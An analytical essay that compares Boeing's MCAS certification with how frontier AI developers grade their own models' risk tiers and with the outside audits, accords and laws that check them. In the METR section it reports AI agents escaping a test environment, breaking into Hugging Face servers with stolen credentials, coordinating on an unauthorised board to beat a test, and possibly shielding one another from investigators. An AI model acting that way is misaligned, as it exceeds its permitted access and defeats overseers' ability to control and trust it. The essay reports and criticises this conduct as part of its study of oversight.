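- Its analysis of combined failures covered one worst case for the angle sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic and didn't revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Both crashes began with a single false sensor, which looked milder on paper.

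The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a failure analysis that rated an angle sensor fault as potentially catastrophic but accepted the risk because the fault was considered extremely remote. The analysis never reached the FAA. The FAA engineer who recommended delegating the system safety assessment to Boeing said he did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

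Some people inside Boeing asked the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, the same engineer recommended looking into it further. Those at a meeting that month decided no redesign was necessary. No rule specifically required anyone to tell the FAA, and nobody did. A more independent assessor would have had less reason to drop the issue, though they might not have spotted anything these engineers missed.

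### What the reports dispute

The official reports largely agree on these events. They differ over who was at fault and whether the rules failed or people failed to use them properly.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It wrote to the House committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and had called it "new". It also maintains that it told regulators about the low-speed extension and that FAA staff saw it working in flight tests. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) partly supports this. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training said they did not. The House report argues that Boeing deliberately played down MCAS to avoid cost and scrutiny, and the 2013 notes are strong evidence of that motive. However, the report concedes that it is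 difficult to tell whether Boeing removed MCAS from training manuals and kept silent about the ten-second test to deceive or through poor judgement.

There is less disagreement about whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules. The Department of Transportation OIG found that they had followed the established certification process. Two senior Republicans on the House committee said much the same in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), adding that the FAA and Boeing must re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The Democratic staff accepted that the aircraft was compliant but concluded that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The staff's reading is better because, if a manufacturer can follow the process and still reduce scrutiny of its own system through an untested assumption, correcting that one assumption will not be enough.

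Delegation is harder to judge. The House staff blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but it believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. Nobody can test this, and the FAA flight-test staff who knew about the stronger version of MCAS did not stop it.

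### The reforms that followed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both angle sensors and agreed to describe it in the pilots' manuals. In May 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency published a plan to address problems that a special committee had found in aircraft certification. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. The act requires airliner makers to disclose to the FAA any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it works and how it can fail. It also gives the FAA approval over who serves in units like Boeing's.

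Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review made their own recommendations, which did not have to represent a consensus. One would require manufacturers to point out any functional change as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard classification. Like the I3 review in ISO 26262, this would prevent a low rating from going unchecked because it is low. Another would encourage manufacturers to have a safety group that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design. The members also wanted the FAA to base pilot response times on scientific studies and to require manufacturers to justify the times they assume.

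The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit, and two remain open. One concerns the role of the FAA's pilot-training and operations specialists in certification. The other is to update the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft by examining only the changes and the areas they affect.

Pilot response time was a problem again during the MAX's recertification. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

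## How frontier developers decide their own tiers

Unlike Boeing, which had to grade MCAS on a scale that regulators had written, a frontier developer writes its own scale. It also tests its own model, decides where the model belongs on the scale, and can revise the scale afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each divide these jobs among their staff differently.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

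Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. This version has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and are called CB-1 and CB-2 in the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The third threshold covers models with so much access and responsibility that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research.

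For now, Anthropic applies the research threshold only to AI research, and there are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain, so a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

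Anthropic compares the current pace with both the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI and the pace it would expect today without that help. The second baseline is difficult to set because someone has to estimate a pace that nobody can observe.

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, using tests run by the company and, where appropriate, by outsiders. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold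 the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead gives a major role to "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

The Responsible Scaling Officer does several of these jobs. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the officer also interprets it and approves decisions about particular models. The equivalent in the chemical plant would be one manager who helps define SIL 2, decides what counts as a dangerous failure, and signs the start-up papers. The policy does limit this power. The board must approve any change, in consultation with the trust. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a breach report is about the officer, at least one of the people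 who can receive it is a board member.

Crossing a threshold has weaker consequences than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but a chemical company whose shutdown function requires SIL 3 can't use SIL 2 on the grounds that a competitor does.

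### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two tiers for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

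In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers, including some for harmful manipulation and loss of control. It explains how the company's practices align with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

OpenAI's staff start with automated tests that they can repeat with little effort, and follow up with closer studies when the results warrant them. They write up the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more testing, and later considers whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership appoints the group, which can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes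 the decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Changes to the framework also go from the advisory group to the leadership. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1, the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions, and looks for signs of them throughout a model's life. It has also used alert thresholds, set below the critical levels to leave time for preparation. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached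 the critical level. The company's staff therefore had to decide both where to set the alert threshold and whether a model that reached it had also reached the critical level.

Under the 2025 versions, a model that reached a critical level needed a safety case, and a corporate governance body had to find it adequate before general release. Version 2.0 gave examples of bodies that might review the company's response to an alert: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which of them would review a given response.

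Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a section on governance. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The company's summary page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions in 23 months and provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", which leaves much to the company's discretion.

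### Where the internal reviewers fit on the IEC scale

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and changes thresholds | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership approves | the company; approving body unclear |
| Runs the tests | mainly internal specialists | mainly internal specialists | mainly internal specialists |
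| Interprets the results | internal specialists | Safety Advisory Group | internal specialists, then probably a council |
| Reviews | other employees | Safety Advisory Group | a corporate council |
| Decides | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | chief executive or a delegate | a corporate council |
| Reviewer's nearest step in IEC 61508 | independent person | independent person, at most | department, possibly organization |

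IEC 61508 has no entry for AI companies, so the last row is an interpretation. An Anthropic employee who comments on a draft without having worked on it counts as an independent person. The policy doesn't require reviewers to come from another department or have a different manager, so as a group they can't count as any higher level of independence.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to classify. The officer may have had nothing to do with the tests, but is directly responsible for the policy and shares the decision to release. An IEC assessor has neither that responsibility nor a say in the release. A determined officer could therefore stop a model that an IEC assessor could only object to, but if the officer wants the launch to go ahead, there is no independent person to challenge it.

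OpenAI's advisory group includes people from several departments. Some may have had no part in building the model, which would make them independent persons. Others may run the teams that built it. Because its members come from across the company, the group isn't an independent department in the IEC's sense, however senior they are.

Because of its size, Google has the best chance of reaching a higher level of independence. A compliance council at the parent company, with its own managers and staff, could resemble the chemical group's separate safety division, which counts as an independent organization. But that depends on whether the council has its own resources and whether it examines the evidence itself or relies on a summary from Google DeepMind, neither of which is clear from the published framework.

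Boards and trustees are more separate from the engineers than any of these reviewers, but they mostly oversee a decision rather than assess the evidence from scratch. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, even the trust is not fully separate from the people whose work it oversees.

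Anthropic has also tried using Claude as a reviewer, an option the IEC committee never considered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that models like Claude pursue aims of their own. Claude may well spot errors that people miss, but it is a product of the company under assessment and is closely related to the models whose risk is being assessed.

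For comparison, the IEC's table of consequences calls for an independent organization to check the hazard analysis when a failure could kill very many people. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

### Three decisions and their evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first model to get them. The company had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%.

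The trial measured how much the model improved a written plan, but the threshold was whether the model could significantly help someone get a weapon. People who can write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic's specialists had to judge what the improvement in plans implied about the model's ability to help someone get a weapon, and they leaned towards caution.

Staff surveys have mattered more in assessing whether models can do AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the automated tests for this ability had become too easy for the model. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees used the model every day and were well placed to judge it, but the sample was small and they worked for the company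 that wanted to release it. In IEC terms, a survey like this is evidence for an assessor to weigh and shouldn't replace the assessor.

OpenAI made a similar decision to Anthropic's on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any product, and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Its tests covered areas such as knowledge of biological threats and laboratory troubleshooting. Strong results on these tests made the danger plausible but did not demonstrate it, so this decision was also a precaution.

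A year later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the tier above. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. A model reaches that tier if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI based its judgment on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

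By contrast, Anthropic concluded in a system card dated 9 November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence. Sixteen people worked on a task involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another sixteen on a task involving rare earths. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

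However, no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Those are serious faults in a substitute for a world-leading specialist, and Mowshowitz agrees with the decision. Here Anthropic did measure the capability, or at least a plausible proxy for it, and explicitly claimed that the model fell short. But the measurements relied on the graders' opinions and the participants' own estimates, and Anthropic did not say what score would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz asks for that number, and an engineer working on a SIL 2 function could immediately give the equivalent one.

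Developers rely heavily on comparison with earlier models when they make these decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 largely because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is sensible for one release, but over many releases modest differences can add up to a large one, as successive changes to MCAS did. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the CB-2 decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. A company that releases a model every few weeks will be tempted to run fewer of them.

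Anthropic's other decision about Mythos 5.2 was less certain. The model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers, and METR (2026), an outside evaluator, also thought full automation unlikely. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold for the pace of progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". But the next day, in an amended stock-market filing, the company stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the card with the filing and finds them compatible. The card was about one model, while the filing was about the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

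They are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. That rule is sound, since a doubling shows up in benchmark results only after the research behind it is over, but it makes the tier depend on a forecast. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so readers have no way to check whether the forecast is right.

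### Setting both the threshold and the result

Anthropic and OpenAI published all these decisions, usually with their reasons. No accredited body certifies the decisions. In ISO terms, each one is a declaration, and the company making it also wrote the requirements.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West criticised this arrangement in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They point out that engineers working on nuclear power and other dangerous technologies have to meet risk limits that society came to accept. AI has no agreed limits of this kind. In their view, AI companies and the safety organisations around them have taken over the decision about how much risk to accept, which belongs to democratic politics, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones that permit more risk.

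The contrast with older industries is slightly overstated, because IEC 61508 also leaves the estimates behind a SIL to its users. But a company that has settled on a probability of 0.005 can't move the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, while a frontier developer can do something close to that with its own tiers.

Anthropic's change log has two examples. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On 8 July 2026, it revised the research threshold for the second time that year. Under the new wording, a model would not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, a week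 after that revision. METR, which saw the unredacted version, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and both are reasonable. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards. It also said that the research threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady pace of progress may not be a sign of this. The timing doesn't prove anything about Anthropic's motive, but if Boeing had rewritten the definition of "catastrophic" a week before it graded MCAS, few people would have accepted even a good reason without independent confirmation.

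A developer can also keep a threshold unchanged but discount a test result that reaches it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a version of the model with reduced safety training scored within the range for the company's Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold in a simulated influence campaign. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and used simulated targets instead of people. Both objections are fair, but they would have applied equally to a low score, and an outside assessor might have asked for a better test before accepting either result.

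Mowshowitz describes the whole procedure as a matter of "vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them. He adds that the decisions are usually good. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the company needs that the safeguards work. Without a specified level, the company also has to use its own judgement to decide whether it has met the requirement.

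The developers can reasonably reply that they know their models better than anyone else does. Their staff have used the unreleased versions, know what went into the training, and can test a model without its safeguards. An outsider with a few weeks of access would miss things. When in doubt, both companies have put models in a higher tier than the evidence strictly required, as with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. They also publish their reasoning, so critics can challenge it. Anthropic (2026) gave more transparency and accountability as one aim of its rewritten policy.

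The upward classifications are strong evidence that the companies were not bent on avoiding their own rules. But the developers gave up less than it may seem, because Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both launched, with safeguards ready, on the day their developers announced the higher tier. A harder test is whether a developer will choose the higher tier when doing so would delay a launch, and there are few examples so far. OpenAI's pause on some internal work with Astra is one. Another may be Anthropic's decision to hold back the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures catch up, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

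Anthropic has not always chosen the higher tier when in doubt. In May 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards. In November 2026, the company was uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the research threshold, but left the model below it.

Even a developer that knows its model well may not notice in time that its research has accelerated. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. In its own policy, Anthropic goes well beyond publishing reasons and proposes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

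## What outside checks exist on developers' decisions

Third parties do not yet have the role that Anthropic proposes for them. They test frontier models and comment on developers' evidence, but mostly at a developer's invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers typically grant deeper access through custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

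The value of a check therefore depends heavily on its terms. The table compares the main voluntary ones.

| Check | What triggers it | Who chooses and pays | Access | What becomes public | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | agreement with the developer | government staff, at public expense | models before and after release | usually a summary | no |
| METR and similar evaluators | developer's invitation | developer invites; payment varies | negotiated each time | evaluator's report, often with redactions | no |
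| Review under Anthropic's policy | conditions in the policy | Anthropic chooses | Risk Report with few or no redactions | reviewer's opinion | no |
| White House accord | deadline of 31 December 2026 | developer hires | no published terms | no published terms | no |

### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with CAISI's predecessor to share major new models before and after release. Developers don't choose or pay the officials who run the tests, so those officials count as an independent organization in IEC terms. But developers have a lot of influence over which version the officials test, how long before launch they get it, and which safeguards are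 switched off.

Both institutes worked on ChatGPT agent, the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse, with access to unreleased prototypes, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

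The institutes' tests made the product safer and supplied evidence, but OpenAI still assessed whether the model belonged in the High tier and whether its safeguards were good enough for launch. Customers were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR, the nonprofit that questioned Anthropic's research threshold, also carried out the best-known outside review of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then brought in METR to investigate.

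Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did the work without payment, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two previously believed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking test. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so METR may not have discovered all the new figures, but METR's investigation at least gave the public a second source for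 them.

The investigation had serious limits. Critics pointed out that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. The investigators also analysed the agents' transcripts with an AI model that was responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If that model had been trying to protect the other agents, they could have missed it. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence because, according to noze, 7% of those examined were spoofed.

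To its credit, OpenAI let the investigators return twice after their initial access proved insufficient. But an assessor under IEC 61508 has a right to all the relevant people, information and equipment from the start. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction removed a password or an inconvenient finding.

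METR examined an incident, not a developer's decision about a capability tier. The Decoder reported that METR had already called in July for a more regular procedure, in which companies would log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies.

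The *Frontier Risk Report* resulted from a more unusual agreement. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, describes the terms for the four participating companies. Each company could redact claims before approving them for disclosure. The companies saw a draft about a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text. Until publication, a company could withdraw silently, and METR would treat it as never having taken part.

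If those were the terms, they probably made it easier for companies to agree, but they also limit what readers can conclude. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left. The public would have seen a report on four companies, with no way of knowing that two others had left.

### External review in the companies' own policies

Anthropic's policy, as rewritten in February 2026, requires outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The company chooses the reviewers, who must be experts without major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and give their views publicly. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet meet the conditions for compulsory review, but that it was already running trials.

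METR's review of the August Risk Report shows the strength and the weakness of this kind of arrangement. METR saw the unredacted text and was free to publish its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the research threshold, but its disagreement did not move any model to a higher tier. An assessor under IEC 61508 can't keep a plant closed either, but must give a clear verdict. A reviewer who calls a crossing "plausible" makes it easier for the company to continue.

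OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves more to the company's discretion. It provides for outside evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities when OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Google DeepMind's wording, "where required or appropriate", is even looser. A team that wrongly believes its model is harmless could therefore also conclude that the model needs no outside evaluation.

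### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

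Korbak said that OpenAI told him the reason for dismissing him was the way he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

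In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, even to an evaluator it has invited. Korbak's account could be accurate even if OpenAI did not act out of hostility to METR, since "the way he communicated" might refer to a real breach of OpenAI's rules.

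Even so, the case shows a weakness in voluntary reviews. Assessors learn a lot from talking with engineers, such as which test nobody trusts or which warning a manager ignored. Employees who think a colleague lost their job over such a conversation will say less, even if they are mistaken about the reason. A contract that gives assessors access to staff needs to specify what staff may tell them and protect those who stay within those limits.

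### The White House accord

The month before the dismissals, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the commitment the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no similar commitments.

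On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a team to oversee them, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

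The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce by then how it will put technical controls in place. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

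Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because an auditor may start work a month before the company has the standards to audit. The missing terms matter more, because a large accounting firm that checks whether meetings took place and a team of specialists who test the model could both be an "external auditor", and the companies can choose either.

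### Rules in the European Union

Laws add obligations that a developer cannot drop at will, but they don't always require an outside assessor. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress.

| Rule | What triggers a check | Who chooses the assessor | Access | What becomes public | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | a model with systemic risk, with two exceptions | developer | enough to evaluate the model | a summary, where necessary | no |
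| EU AI Office | missing information or a suspected systemic risk | AI Office | the model, including source code | no fixed report | can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | no outside check required | not applicable | not applicable | developer's framework and reports | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | no outside audit required | not applicable | not applicable | developer's framework and reports | no |
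| FRONTIER Act: audit | every year | developer | records, staff and systems | summary and redacted report | no |
| FRONTIER Act: verification | continuous, with reports at least every six months | developer, from licensed bodies | records, staff and systems | summary and redacted report | only through the Commerce Secretary |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

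Under the safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. This isn't required if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

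Under the first exception, no one has to repeat an expensive test after a trivial update. The code sets conditions for using the exception, including a comparison of benchmark scores. But the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is as safe as the old one. Boeing made a similar judgement when it decided that the low-speed version of MCAS needed no new analysis.

The second exception is most likely to apply to new and unusual risks, because qualified evaluators for them will be hardest to find. The developer's own staff will also have the least experience with these risks. IEC 61508, by contrast, treats inexperience as a reason for a more independent assessor.

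The developer sends a detailed report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The report includes any outside evaluations or explains why there are none. The public sees a summarised version only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the AI Office may know much more than other outsiders about how a developer reached its decision.

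Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. If a developer provides insufficient information, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model's programming interface or source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.

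The Commission can then require a developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than an IEC assessor's. But developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so an investigation may begin when millions of people are already using it.

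### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

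The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A developer could therefore face a penalty for skipping an external review only if it had promised one. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, though publicity may encourage them to be more specific.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows much the same model as the California law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which gives the state some expertise of its own. The act does not require developers to hire an independent auditor.

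In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, under which the state will certify independent evaluators of AI and keep a register of auditors, as Lau and colleagues report. Until then, almost anyone could claim either title. Certification can help a developer find a competent evaluator and makes it harder to pass off a friendly consultant as one, but it doesn't require the developer to hire one.

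A court could also impose a check that no statute requires. Lau and colleagues describe Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

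The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has two main levels of outside checking. Both apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | yearly compliance audit |
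| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | yearly compliance audit and a licensed verification organization |

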